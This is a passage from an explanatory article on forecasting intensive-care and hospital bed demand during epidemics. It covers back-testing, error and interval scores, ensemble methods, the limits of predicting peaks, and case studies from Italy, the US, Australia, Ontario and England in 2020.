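| Lombardy, exponential (Grasselli and colleagues) | r = 0.246 | 720 beds before the outbreak | 14,542 admissions by 20 March | About 1,780 | Constant growth for 13 days |
| England, first version (Deasy and colleagues) | Fitted separately for each region | 4,127 beds in seven regions | Five regions over capacity within two weeks | National peak about 70% of normal beds | Growth fitted to ten days of inconsistent case counts |
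| Australia (Meares and Jones) | 20% a day | 2,300 beds | Full about 5 April | Peak of about 100 patients | Imported cases and measures already in force |
| Australia (Grattan Institute) | Doubling every 3 or 4 days | All current ICU beds | Full on 11 or 18 April | Peak of about 100 patients | Imported cases and measures already in force |
| Australia (Price and colleagues) | Reproduction number constant after 5 April | 1,100 beds | Well below capacity, 14 to 28 April | Well below capacity | No significant error, but an easy test |
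| Ontario, November, two weeks | 1% to 5% a day | 150 patients | Above 150 in every scenario | Passed on 23 November | No significant error |
| Ontario, November, worst case | 5% a day | 400 patients | Above 400 within six weeks | About 280 | Growth averaged 2.5% a day |
| Ontario, December, ten days | Several scenarios | 300 patients | Above 300 within ten days | About 340 | No significant error, but little growth needed |
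| Ontario, December, worst case | About 7% a day implied | 1,500 patients | Above 1,500 by mid-January 2021 | About 400 | Growth was below 2% a day |

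## How accuracy falls with the forecast horizon, and which methods do better

The dated projections of 2020 and 2021 show how individual calculations went wrong, but there are too few to show which method to trust. Researchers find that out by running each method on many past dates and comparing its errors at different horizons.

### Testing a method on past data

In a back-test, a researcher picks a past date, hides all later data, makes a forecast and compares it with the outcome. The researcher then moves forward a week and repeats this.

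A test on past data must hide later corrections to the counts, because they give a method information that no planner had at the time. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, list incomplete first reports among the main difficulties in forecasting American influenza and COVID-19 admissions. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, found signs of an advantage from corrected data when they reran the UK Health Security Agency's models after the winter, using that data and the models' final settings. The reruns usually scored better than the forecasts the agency had issued, even though corrections changed the counts by only 1.3% on average for COVID-19 and 4% for influenza.

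A method also needs testing on a period that wasn't used to build it. Diz-Rosales, Lombardía and Morales (2024), in *An statistical analysis of COVID-19 intensive care unit bed occupancy data*, fitted their model to 182 days of ICU occupancy in the Spanish region of Castilla y León and tested it on the next 308 days. The Delta and Omicron variants both became dominant during those 308 days, so the test included conditions that were absent from the data used to fit the model.

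Researchers should also compare every method with a no-change forecast, which assumes that the latest count will persist. A method that can't beat this forecast is useless, however small its errors. All methods do well in quiet months, so a good average over a year can hide failures in the few weeks when beds are filling. Researchers therefore score periods of growth, peaks and declines separately.

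### Measuring the errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average gap between forecast and outcome, as a percentage of the outcome, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. Suppose that the invented region, with 24 patients in intensive care, imposed its restrictions a week ago. A planner who doesn't know that infections have turned projects constant growth at r = 0.14, with a 95% range for r of 0.11 to 0.17:

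| Horizon | Actual patients | Constant growth | Error | 95% range | No change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 65 | 65 | 0% | 52 to 80 | 24 | 63% |
| 14 days | 100 | 172 | 72% | 113 to 262 | 24 | 76% |
| 21 days | 77 | 459 | 496% | 244 to 861 | 24 | 69% |

The MAPE is 189% for constant growth and 69% for no change. These averages don't show that constant growth was perfect at one week and about as bad as no change at two. MAPE also caps the error at 100% for forecasts that are too low, but has no cap for forecasts that are too high.

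Coverage is the share of forecast ranges that contain the outcome. Only one of the three ranges in the table does, so coverage is 33% when it should be 95%. The planner allowed for doubt about the recent growth rate but not for a change in it. (A real test would need many starting dates, since these three outcomes all depend on one forecast.)

Forecasters could get perfect coverage by giving very wide ranges. The interval score discourages this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. For a 95% range, each bed of error beyond the range adds 40 to the score. The 14-day range above is 149 beds wide and misses by 13, so it scores 149 + 40 × 13 = 669. A range of 90 to 300 would have contained the outcome and scored 210. The weighted interval score, which most large evaluations use, combines the scores of several ranges with the error of the central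 forecast. Researchers usually divide it by the score of the no-change forecast, so a relative score below 1 means that the method did better than assuming no change.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

An error in the growth rate compounds. If the true r is 0.14 per day and the planner uses 0.17, the projection is 23% too high after one week, 52% after two and 132% after four, even if the true rate stays constant.

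The planner also has less data on the patients concerned the further ahead the forecast goes. In the invented region, people who will enter intensive care in the next seven days are already in the case reports. Those who will enter in the following seven days have caught the virus but have not yet tested positive. Most later patients are still uninfected. A one-week forecast therefore depends mainly on the ICU fraction, the lag and the length of stay, and a two-week forecast also depends on how fast infections have been growing recently. A four-week forecast requires the planner to predict what the public and the government will do.

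### Italian bed forecasts from one to 14 days ahead

Even a one-day forecast can be poor if the method is wrong. *Regional Resource Assessment During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Italy* tests exponential forecasts against past data from Lombardy. Each forecast extended a curve fitted to total infections by one day, then converted the result into beds using the recent relationship between infections and beds. From 1 to 15 March 2020 the forecast was too high every day, by 12% to 62%. Its average error from 2 March was 28%, whereas repeating the previous day's number of patients would have given an average error of 13%. The forecasts were probably too high partly because each fit went back to the start of the outbreak, when growth was faster.

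Farcomeni, Maruotti and colleagues (2020), in *An ensemble approach to short-term forecast of COVID-19 intensive care occupancy*, did much better by combining two models. One fits a curved trend to all Italian regions together, which makes estimates for small regions steadier. The other treats each region separately and predicts tomorrow's occupancy from recent counts. They averaged the two forecasts, giving more weight to the model that would have predicted the latest day better, and used only the last 15 days of data.

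Farcomeni and colleagues designed their method for forecasts one to five days ahead but reported its accuracy only for the next day. Between 17 March and 27 April 2020, the median error was four beds, or 5%, and their 99% ranges contained the outcome in 99.4% of 840 tests. However, this period was fairly easy to forecast. From 27 March, the number of ICU patients in Italy as a whole changed by less than 4% a day on average, so a forecast of no change would also have had small errors. They did not make that comparison.

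For longer horizons, *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* compares three curves that level off. The researchers made national forecasts on four dates from 16 to 22 March 2020 and averaged the percentage errors over all the days up to each horizon:

| Curve | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 1.25% | 2.96% | 7.64% |
| Gompertz | 2.14% | 4.41% | 11.12% |
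| Logistic | 3.75% | 6.75% | 10.37% |

The error of 7.64% over two weeks makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the starting number of patients was already known and only the change had to be forecast. The researchers call the quantity cumulative admissions, but they subtracted discharges, so it is the number of patients in beds, which is what a planner needs. On 20 March Italy had 2,655 ICU patients, and the Harvey curve projected 4,773 for 3 April. The actual number was 4,068, so the forecast was 17% too high, but the projected increase of 2,118 was 50% too high. Averaging over all 14 days lowers the error further, because the first few days are easy to forecast.

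The curve was still useful, because a no-change forecast from 20 March would have been 35% too low on 3 April, and constant growth at the previous two days' rate would have given about 8,100 patients, twice the actual number. The accuracy of the regional forecasts varied widely. The forecast for Lombardy was 1,300 patients against an actual 1,381, but for Veneto it was 1,008 against 335.

### American case forecasts when growth changed

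The largest test of case forecasts comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many teams in one format. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million of these forecasts, made between July 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. Only seven of the 22 teams beat the no-change forecast for states, and 11 did so nationally.

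The teams were also far too confident. Their 95% ranges should have missed one outcome in 20, but some teams' ranges missed about three in four. The share of outcomes inside these ranges fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter wave of 2020 and again in the Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020 it was below 50% even one week ahead, and even for the hub's ensemble, which combined all the teams' submissions.

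Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to divide each state's epidemic into periods of growth, peak, decline and low point. Most teams did worst during growth, when they generally forecast too few cases, and second worst during decline, when they generally forecast too many. Forecasts of a clear rise were most common when cases were peaking. The no-change forecast, which always predicts a flat line, did relatively well during growth because its ranges were wider.

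The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the outcome fell outside the 95% range in most places at every horizon. One team, LNQ-ens1, scored better than the hub's ensemble and had nearly correct coverage, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron.

A planner who projects ICU occupancy from cases also needs to forecast cases for any horizon longer than the lag between a case being reported and ICU admission. Case forecasts are least reliable during fast growth, when the date beds run out matters most.

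### How accurate hospital forecasts are now

Hospital admissions have proved easier to forecast than cases. The CDC runs an influenza challenge, FluSight, in which about 30 teams forecast weekly admissions for the current week and the following three. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared its ensemble with no change over three seasons. For national admissions, the average errors were:

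| Season | Ensemble error (admissions a week) | No-change error | Reduction | Coverage of the ensemble's 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 3,931 | 4,649 | 15% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 2,890 | 3,369 | 14% | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 4,103 | 6,698 | 39% | 92% |

Compared with a forecast of no change, the ensemble reduced the error for individual states by 13%, 16% and 31% in the three seasons. The reduction was largest in 2024–25, although the ensemble's own error was also highest that season. Admissions changed rapidly that winter and peaked more than once, which increased the error of the no-change forecast even more.

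Turning points are still the hardest to forecast. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble beat 27 of 28 individual models that season, yet its 50% ranges missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. Coverage across the models was lowest in the week admissions peaked.

Forecast ranges can also be too wide to settle a decision about beds. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) gave a likely range of 7,300 to 33,000 admissions for the week ending 22 March, with the upper figure 4.5 times the lower. If occupancy were equally uncertain in an epidemic growing at r = 0.14 per day, the projected date when beds run out would span 11 days.

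In England, the UK Health Security Agency forecasts admissions 14 days ahead. Kennedy and colleagues found that its 90% ranges contained close to 90% of outcomes in the winter of 2024–25. The agency also estimated the chances that admissions would rise by at least 20% over the two weeks, fall by at least 20%, or stay between those limits. The outcome it rated most likely occurred in 63% of national forecasts for influenza and 56% of those for COVID-19, but in only 51% and 35% of forecasts for local health areas. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. These results leave out some of the hardest dates to forecast, because the agency issued no forecasts over the Christmas break, when influenza admissions peaked.

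Newer machine-learning methods can score well and still be overconfident. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which adapts a technique used in AI image generators. It ranked 24th of 27 models in FluSight's 2023–24 season and was among the best in 2024–25. But its 90% ranges contained only 53% of outcomes, so a planner who relied on the upper end would have been unprepared far too often.

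None of these recent evaluations covers intensive-care occupancy. Occupancy usually changes more slowly than admissions, which makes it easier to forecast a few days ahead. But forecasting it from admissions also requires estimates of the share of admitted patients who need intensive care and how long they stay.

The CDC doesn't try to forecast a whole season. According to its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the August 2024 outlook offered possible scenarios and "was not intended as a prediction or a forecast".

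### Alternatives to constant growth

The simplest alternative is damped growth, in which the planner assumes that the growth rate will shrink steadily. If r falls by a constant proportion k each day, N patients today become

N × exp(r × (1 − e^(−kt)) / k)

after t days. Suppose the invented region's growth rate of 0.14 halves every two weeks, so k is about 0.05. Its 200 beds then fill on day 28 instead of day 15. If the rate halves every week, occupancy levels off just below 100 and the beds never fill. The result depends heavily on k, which the planner has to choose from experience of earlier waves. Damping is most useful beyond the first week or two, when constant growth has usually become implausible but the data don't yet show a slowdown.

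Kennedy and colleagues' results support switching to flatter forecasts near a peak, though nobody knows in advance when the peak will come. They combined the agency's influenza models in groups of three and measured how each model affected the group's score. The model that extended recent growth almost exponentially worsened the score most around the peak, while models that projected a flat line or a return towards the average did well there. The near-exponential model was reasonable before and after the peak.

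Fitting a saturating curve estimates the slowdown from the data. A logistic curve rises to a ceiling and is symmetrical around its steepest point, whereas a Gompertz curve slows more gradually. The Gompertz curve is damped growth with k fitted to the data instead of chosen. Harvey's model includes both curves as special cases. It predicts the logarithm of each day's increase from the date and the logarithm of the total so far.

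These curves work best once growth has clearly begun to slow. Even then, choosing between them in advance is hard. In the Italian test, the Gompertz curve gave the best 14-day forecast on 16 March, with an average error of 5%, but the worst on 20 March, with 16%. The logistic curve was the worst of the three on 16 March and the best on 20 and 22 March. Harvey's model was the best on only one of the four dates, but it had the lowest average error overall because its forecasts were never much worse than the best curve's.

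A transmission model simulates how people infect one another and then become ill, so it can include a planned lockdown, a new variant or growing immunity. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* (Massey, Boennec and colleagues, 2024) used one to forecast four weeks ahead. In this type of model, a patient's chance of leaving hospital can depend on how long they have already been there. Transmission models are the natural choice for conditional projections, such as what would happen if schools closed on Monday. They need more assumptions than a fitted curve, and a model that leaves out changes in behaviour has little advantage when cases switch between rising and falling. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast.

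Improving the input data can help a forecast more than fitting a better curve. Planners can start from hospital admissions, which depend less on testing than reported cases do, and many ICU patients spend time on an ordinary ward first. Admissions respond later than cases to a change in transmission, though, so cases remain useful as an early signal. Lopez and colleagues note that forecasts of US deaths and French hospital demand, which generally used reported cases as an input, were more accurate than the US case forecasts.

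The French results come from an Institut Pasteur study, *An ensemble model based on early predictors to forecast COVID-19 healthcare demand*, which tested 12 models and 19 possible predictors on data from September 2020 to March 2021. Adding early predictors could halve the root mean squared error of forecasts 14 days ahead. People's movements and epidemiological data, such as the share of tests that were positive, helped most, and weather helped less. The team then tested an average of the models' forecasts on the next four months of data, which it had not used to build the models.

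*Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* evaluated forecasts for individual hospital groups in England from August 2020 to April 2021. One model used only local cases from a week earlier, and another used past cases and allowed for the usual range of delays before admission. All the models were more accurate than a forecast of no change in most of the situations tested, though accuracy depended on whether the local outbreak was growing or shrinking.

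Averaging several models improves accuracy most dependably, because some of their errors cancel out. Kennedy and colleagues report that the English influenza ensemble scored 58% better than its individual models did on average. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the plain average of the French team's models outperformed each of them on average.

Giving more weight to models that have recently done well has been an unreliable way to improve an ensemble. Frutos and colleagues tested six weighting rules for FluSight. At least one rule beat the unweighted ensemble each season, but it was a different rule each time. In the national forecasts for 2022–23, two of the rules scored about 3.5 times worse than the unweighted ensemble. A model that was best during the rise of an epidemic may be the worst at the peak. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the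 models share, as happened with the hub's ensemble when Omicron arrived.

### Why early data can't give a precise turning point

Spain imposed a lockdown in March 2020, and by the end of the month growth was clearly slowing. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that no one could have used the data to calculate when the epidemic would peak, because a successful lockdown at first looks almost the same as one that only slows the epidemic.

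In their model, people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they ignore the rules. In the long run, a share p/(p + q) of the population is unconfined. While few people have been infected, infections grow at the transmission rate multiplied by the unconfined share, minus the removal rate (the rate at which infected people recover or die). With typical values from the Spanish data, a transmission rate of 0.425 a day and a removal rate of 0.021 a day, infections eventually fall only if the unconfined share drops below about 5%.

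Castro and colleagues' typical value of p was 0.007. Lowering it to 0.002 changes the outcome completely, but hardly affects the first few weeks:

| | p = 0.007 | p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after 18 days | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Unconfined share in the long run | 10% | 3% |
| Long-run result | Growth continues at r = 0.02 | Cases peak after about two months |

After 18 days, active cases differ by only about 8% between the two, which ordinary noise in the counts could easily hide.

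Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March, 18 days after schools closed. The curve matched the past data well, but the plausible futures included both a peak and renewed exponential growth. The model gave a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. Because the measures had changed, and because a single outcome is a poor test of a probability, the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong.

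Better data would not have solved the problem. The researchers simulated an epidemic without reporting errors, in which confinement slowed growth but didn't stop it, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The range of possible futures was still very wide. Their fitting method allowed for noise even though there was none, so the test shows how quickly small uncertainties grow, not that perfect data would be worthless. The end of the epidemic was just as hard to date. Using data up to three weeks after the peak, they could only narrow the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 to a period of about three months.

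The Italian forecasts are only weak evidence against this. Harvey's model correctly predicted that the daily increase in ICU patients would peak between 17 and 21 March, but it used a saturating curve, which always has a turning point. Such a curve can't represent an epidemic that slows down and then keeps growing, so it would have predicted a peak in Italy even if the lockdown had been too weak to cause one.

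Castro and colleagues' argument allows for short-term forecasts and for probabilities of different outcomes, provided that the measures and people's behaviour stay the same. It also allows planners to forecast a peak in bed use once infections have started to fall. In the invented region, where occupancy peaks about 21 days after infections start to fall, a planner who has good evidence of the fall within 10 days can forecast the peak about 11 days ahead.

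## Stating a projection and judging it afterwards

Suppose that today is 1 March in the invented region. A planner who has done the calculation could tell the government:

> We will run out of intensive-care beds on 16 March.

The government can't tell from this how firm the date is, which beds the planner counted, or whether acting now would help. If it acts and the beds never fill, the statement will look false. A better version would be:

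> If the number of epidemic patients in intensive care keeps growing by about 15% a day, the region will need more than 200 beds around 16 March, and probably between 13 and 21 March. We counted 24 patients on 1 March and estimated growth from cases reported up to that day. The 200 beds include 60 that hospitals would free by postponing planned operations and 40 that they would still have to staff. Restrictions and behaviour changes since mid-February may not show in these data yet. They could delay the date or prevent the beds from ever filling. We will replace this projection on 8 March, or sooner if restrictions change.

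The condition comes first because the range covers uncertainty about the growth rate and the number of beds, but not the chance that growth will change. Specifying which beds are counted prevents a misunderstanding, since the 100 beds free on a normal day would fill by 11 March. The projection expires after a week because the growth rate is estimated from two weeks of cases, and half of those will be new by then.

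SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections and Scenarios*, dated 28 October 2020, contains most of these elements. It gives the last day of data (26 October), a six-week horizon and a range for each curve. It also warns that the data may not yet show the effect of recent measures.

SPI-M-O added curves for strict measures that would cut the reproduction number to 0.6, starting on either 2 or 9 November. A government needs this kind of comparison because the date when beds run out doesn't show what acting would achieve. In the invented region, even if schools, restaurants and most shops closed today, demand would still peak at 160 to 267 beds in late March, depending on how much delays vary between patients.

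Planners should also say how likely they think a projection's condition is to hold. The Australian projections of March 2020 depended on continued growth in cases, which was already unlikely once the country had closed its border.

### Warnings that change the outcome

If a government acts on a warning and the beds never fill, the warning may have prevented a shortage or may have been wrong. According to *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system*, Austrian law from summer 2020 allowed the government to issue stay-at-home orders only if healthcare capacity was in danger of running out. A forecast of full beds could therefore help justify measures that would keep the beds from filling.

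*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) traces such effects from the Imperial College report of March 2020. A graph in the report showed projected demand for intensive-care beds far above the number available. The paper cites a suggestion that some members of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, first learned from this graph how large the gap was. SAGE recommended closing schools two days after discussing the report, and ministers adopted most of the report's proposals within days. The graph may also have persuaded members of the public to reduce their contacts, though the researchers consider this more speculative.

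The researchers argue that the government's response didn't prove the report's figures wrong, because these were conditional projections. They compare the modeller to a doctor who warns a patient about a likely heart attack. If the patient stops smoking and stays healthy, nobody concludes that the doctor was incompetent.

The comparison is fair, but a doctor can point to thousands of patients who kept smoking. An epidemic modeller usually has no such group, so a projection whose condition fails is neither refuted nor confirmed. Van Basshuysen and colleagues also reject exaggerating a projection to produce a good effect. They think a model's influence may count when people assess afterwards what it achieved, but should not affect how it is built.

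### The dispute over forecasting failure

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argue that models misled governments about hospital demand. They write that very few hospitals came under stress, and only for a couple of weeks, while most kept wards largely empty for patients who never came. They also object to scientists who credit lockdowns with the whole gap between projections and outcomes, calling this a "slippery, defensive path". If any shortfall counts as proof that the measures worked, no overestimate can count against a model.

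Some failed projections are hard to excuse by pointing to restrictions imposed afterwards. One model projected more than 23,000 deaths in the US state of Georgia within a month of its reopening, but 896 people died. Georgia was lifting restrictions, so new ones can't explain the gap. Forecasts of deaths just one day ahead also did badly, and no policy can change the next day's deaths much. Sweden is a similar case because its restrictions were mild. A Swedish team projected 96,000 deaths by 1 July 2020, and *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* gives the actual number as 5,689. Voluntary caution probably explains some of that difference, but a general appeal to behaviour isn't enough to explain a 17-fold error.

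Ioannidis and colleagues' description of hospitals is too favourable, however. In Lombardy and Madrid, COVID-19 patients in intensive care outnumbered the intensive-care beds that existed before the outbreak, and almost a third of English hospitals filled all their ventilator beds at some point. Their paper also shows how easy it is to misstate bed figures. The June preprint refers to a forecast that New York would need 140,000 intensive-care beds, but the version accepted in August changes this to "beds".

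In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) reply that once people act on a forecast, its accuracy is no longer a fair test of it. They read such a forecast as a warning: "if you do not act, these are the costs". They also argue that the risks are unequal, because a government that waits for firm evidence of a disaster may get it only when acting has become far more expensive.

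Overestimating the growth rate r raises the projection by more than an equal underestimate lowers it, because r is in the exponent. The invented region's three-week projection was 459 patients, with a range of 244 to 861, and the average of those two limits is 552. Uncertainty about growth therefore raises the expected number of patients, so a planner who is unsure of r should prepare for more than the central projection.

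The two sides disagree less about early action than their tone suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that an immediate lockdown made sense while tens of millions of deaths were possible. They object to prolonging it after better data had arrived, and to considering worst cases for the disease but not for the harm that lockdowns cause. Taleb and colleagues answer that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for pandemics, because a few extreme events account for so many of the deaths that averages are unreliable. Ioannidis and colleagues object that the evidence for this is a list of 72 famous outbreaks, which leaves out countless small ones. Taleb and colleagues reply that the list covers outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths and that they study extremes deliberately.

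That argument matters for deciding whether to contain a new disease, but much less for projecting beds two weeks ahead. Most of the patients who will need those beds are already infected, so their number can't grow without limit, and a planner can weigh the consequences of each option in the usual way. The delay between infection and intensive care also limits how far a forecaster can claim that action prevented a projected shortage.

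### Finding the source of an error

Suppose that 90 patients are in intensive care on 16 March instead of the projected 200. The planner can repeat the conversion from cases to beds using the cases actually reported since 1 March and the same ICU fraction, lag and length of stay. If this gives 110 beds, the difference between 200 and 110 comes from the error in projected case growth, and the difference between 110 and 90 comes from the conversion.

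These errors multiply, so it is best to compare them on a log scale:

| Source of error | Calculation | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in cases | ln(200/110) | 0.60 | 75% |
| Conversion into beds | ln(110/90) | 0.20 | 25% |
| Total | ln(200/90) | 0.80 | 100% |

Slower spread can't explain the error in converting cases to occupied beds, because the repeated calculation already includes its effect on cases. The planner should correct the ICU fraction, lag or length of stay before making another projection.

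This is worth doing even when a projection turns out well, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in the estimate of Italy's peak. The method has two weaknesses. If testing expanded after 1 March, the extra cases would make the repeated calculation too high, and too much of the error would be attributed to the conversion and too little to growth. If the beds filled up, occupancy would no longer measure need.

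The next question is why growth slowed. With the region's fixed delays, the patients in intensive care on 16 March caught the virus between about 20 February and 2 March, so a measure that began on 1 March in response to the warning could hardly have affected them. If delays vary between patients, a strong measure could have reduced the number in intensive care by about a third, to roughly 130, which is still above the 110 beds that the reported cases imply. Something else must have slowed the growth in cases, such as earlier restrictions, people's own caution, fewer imported cases or a change in testing.

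A warning deserves credit only for changes that came late enough for it to have caused them. The best check is a comparison with similar places that received no warning or ignored it. Van Basshuysen and colleagues discuss a related proposal to test how well a model projected a policy's effect, instead of the number of patients. They point out that researchers would still have to separate that effect from everything else that changed.

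The pattern of errors in a forecast can reveal their source. *Navigating hospitals safely through the COVID-19 epidemic tide* reports that the first version of a university hospital's forecast in spring 2020, based on other places' epidemics and expert opinion, projected 47 occupied ICU beds and 116 occupied ward beds. The actual numbers were 34 and 66, so the forecast was 38% too high for the ICU and 76% too high for the wards. The ward peak came one day earlier than forecast and the ICU peak 11 days earlier. An error in the number of cases alone would have changed both bed counts by the same proportion, so the assumptions about how patients moved through the hospital must have been partly wrong. The team later replaced them with estimates from its own patients.

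### The costs of false alarms and late warnings

A false alarm can harm patients. Ioannidis and colleagues describe people with heart attacks who avoided hospitals, cancer treatment that was delayed, and hospitals that lost so much income that they laid off staff. A false alarm also reduces trust. Hellewell (2021), an infectious-disease modeller, writes that researchers rarely checked their pandemic predictions afterwards, leaving the public to notice the worst misses and become understandably sceptical. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that doubts about the Imperial College projections may have contributed to the British government's reluctance to impose the short lockdown that SAGE was calling for in autumn 2020.

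A late warning also leads to cancelled care. England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, told a hearing recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020) that hospitals first cancel non-urgent operations, then urgent treatment that isn't an emergency. He said emergency care suffers next, and intensive care fills last.

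Planners can decide how many beds to prepare by comparing C, the cost of preparing a bed that nobody needs, with L, the loss from lacking a bed that somebody needs. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) describe a standard result from inventory planning. The best number to prepare is the one that will be enough with probability 1 − C/L. If C is a tenth of L, the best number is the one with a 90% chance of meeting the need. For 15 March, that is about 225 beds if growth stays constant, compared with a central projection of 172. If C is half of L, the best number is 172.

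This calculation accounts for both the harm from precautions that worries Ioannidis and the unequal risks that Taleb stresses. The government should choose C and L, because choosing them means judging which patients to put at risk.

### Scoring by misallocated beds

Most accuracy scores don't measure whether a forecast would have led to a good decision. Gerding and colleagues therefore propose an allocation score for forecasts that officials use to share out scarce supplies. It measures how many people went without because officials relied on the forecast and sent supplies to the wrong places.

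Suppose officials have ten beds to divide between two towns, and a forecast gives average needs of one and four. With the probability distributions in this example, the best division is two beds for the first town and eight for the second. If the towns then need one and ten, two patients in the second town go without. One would have gone without under any division, because 11 patients needed ten beds. The forecast scores 1 because a better division would have given the other patient a bed. A perfect score is 0.

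A forecast with average needs of two and eight would lead to the same division and get the same score, although its total is twice as high. The allocation score measures only the proportions between places, so it can't be used to judge a crossing date.

Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to 14-day forecasts of US hospital admissions during the Omicron wave, assuming that 15,000 units of a medical resource had to be shared among the states. For 3 January 2022, the JHUAPL-Bucky model had the second-best weighted interval score of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. An allocation based on its forecasts would have left 1,358 people without the resource unnecessarily, partly because Pennsylvania and Michigan would have received too much and Florida and California too little. The CU-select model forecast too few admissions overall but more accurately predicted which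 states would need the most, which would have reduced the avoidable shortfall to 669 people.

Over 13 weeks, the average score was 389 for the ensemble of all the models, 464 for dividing the supply by population and 594 for a forecast of no change. No individual model beat dividing by population. Scores were highest when the total need was close to 15,000, because the division matters less when the supply is far too small or more than enough. An authority with 40 extra ICU beds to place would get the most from good local forecasts when the total need for extra beds is close to 40.

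### The British charts of autumn 2020

On 21 September 2020, the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, showed the British public what would happen if cases kept doubling every seven days. According to the official transcript, *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), he said that at that rate 5,000 cases a day would grow to about 50,000 by mid-October, leading to more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. He called the condition "quite a big if" and said the graph was not a prediction.

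Whether cases reached 50,000 a day depends on what counts as a case. The UK had reported 3,899 the day before the projection, according to DW, and official counts were still below 20,000 a day in mid-October, so reported cases had taken at least ten days to double. But a SAGE document of 14 October estimated 43,000 to 74,000 new infections a day in England alone, according to City A.M.'s *Covid-19 now spreading faster than worst case scenario, Sage warns*. The projected number of deaths proved too low. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020), the microbiologist Simon Clarke noted that England and Wales were already registering nearly 200 a day in the last week of October.

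Vallance and Whitty presented a second set of charts on 31 October, just before Boris Johnson announced another lockdown for England. In the *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), Johnson said that no responsible prime minister could ignore the figures.

The most alarming chart showed winter scenarios, one of which passed 4,000 deaths a day. Modellers had produced them for planning about three weeks earlier. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that the scenarios were deliberately pessimistic. They assumed a reproduction number of 1.3 to 1.5 and almost no effect from the tiers, the local restrictions England had introduced in mid-October. At the parliamentary hearing on 3 November, an MP pointed out that the highest curve already implied about 1,000 deaths a day, when the actual number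 was in the mid-200s. The chart labelled the curves as scenarios, not predictions, but the highest one was already too high when the public saw it. Whitty told MPs that his own advice to ministers had never used anything that looked more than six weeks ahead.

Another chart, in the *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020), projected that COVID-19 patients in England would exceed their spring peak around 20 November and the ordinary acute beds then available around 23 November. By about 4 December they would also exceed the extra acute beds that hospitals could open or free. The analysts estimated demand for beds with ventilators by applying the current share of patients needing ventilation to the total, so any change in that share would have made the estimate wrong. The slide stated its assumptions about capacity but gave single dates, although the underlying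 projection had a range. Whitty told MPs three days later that putting exact dates on such events was "almost impossible".

MPs also asked whether the projections included the effect of the tiers. Vallance said they did, as far as the effect showed in the data. But the data ended on 26 October, less than two weeks after the tiers began, and SPI-M-O had warned that its projections couldn't fully reflect recent measures. Growth had already slowed, according to Whitty's own figures. England had 536 COVID-19 inpatients on 7 September, just over 2,500 at the start of October and 10,000 on 3 November, so the doubling time lengthened from about 11 days to 16 or 17. Whitty argued that infections were falling mainly among young adults, who rarely need hospital care, and that beds would still fill later if the reproduction number stayed above 1.

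The lockdown began on 5 November, so the condition behind the projected bed dates no longer held. By official counts, England had between 14,000 and 15,000 COVID-19 inpatients on 20 November, the day the number was projected to pass the spring peak of about 19,000. The lockdown can explain only part of that gap, because people typically entered hospital about ten days after infection. It better explains the fall that followed. The number passed the spring peak in late December, after the lockdown had ended and a more transmissible variant had spread.

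The government also had to correct its six-week projections, because the slides showed the wrong uncertainty ranges. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that the upper figure for early December fell from 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000. AOL's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* (2020) adds that the government lowered the upper figure for daily hospital admissions, which had been nearly 9,000. According to the corrected slides, the error did not affect the conclusions. The central projections could support that claim, but a hospital preparing for the upper figures would have needed a different plan.

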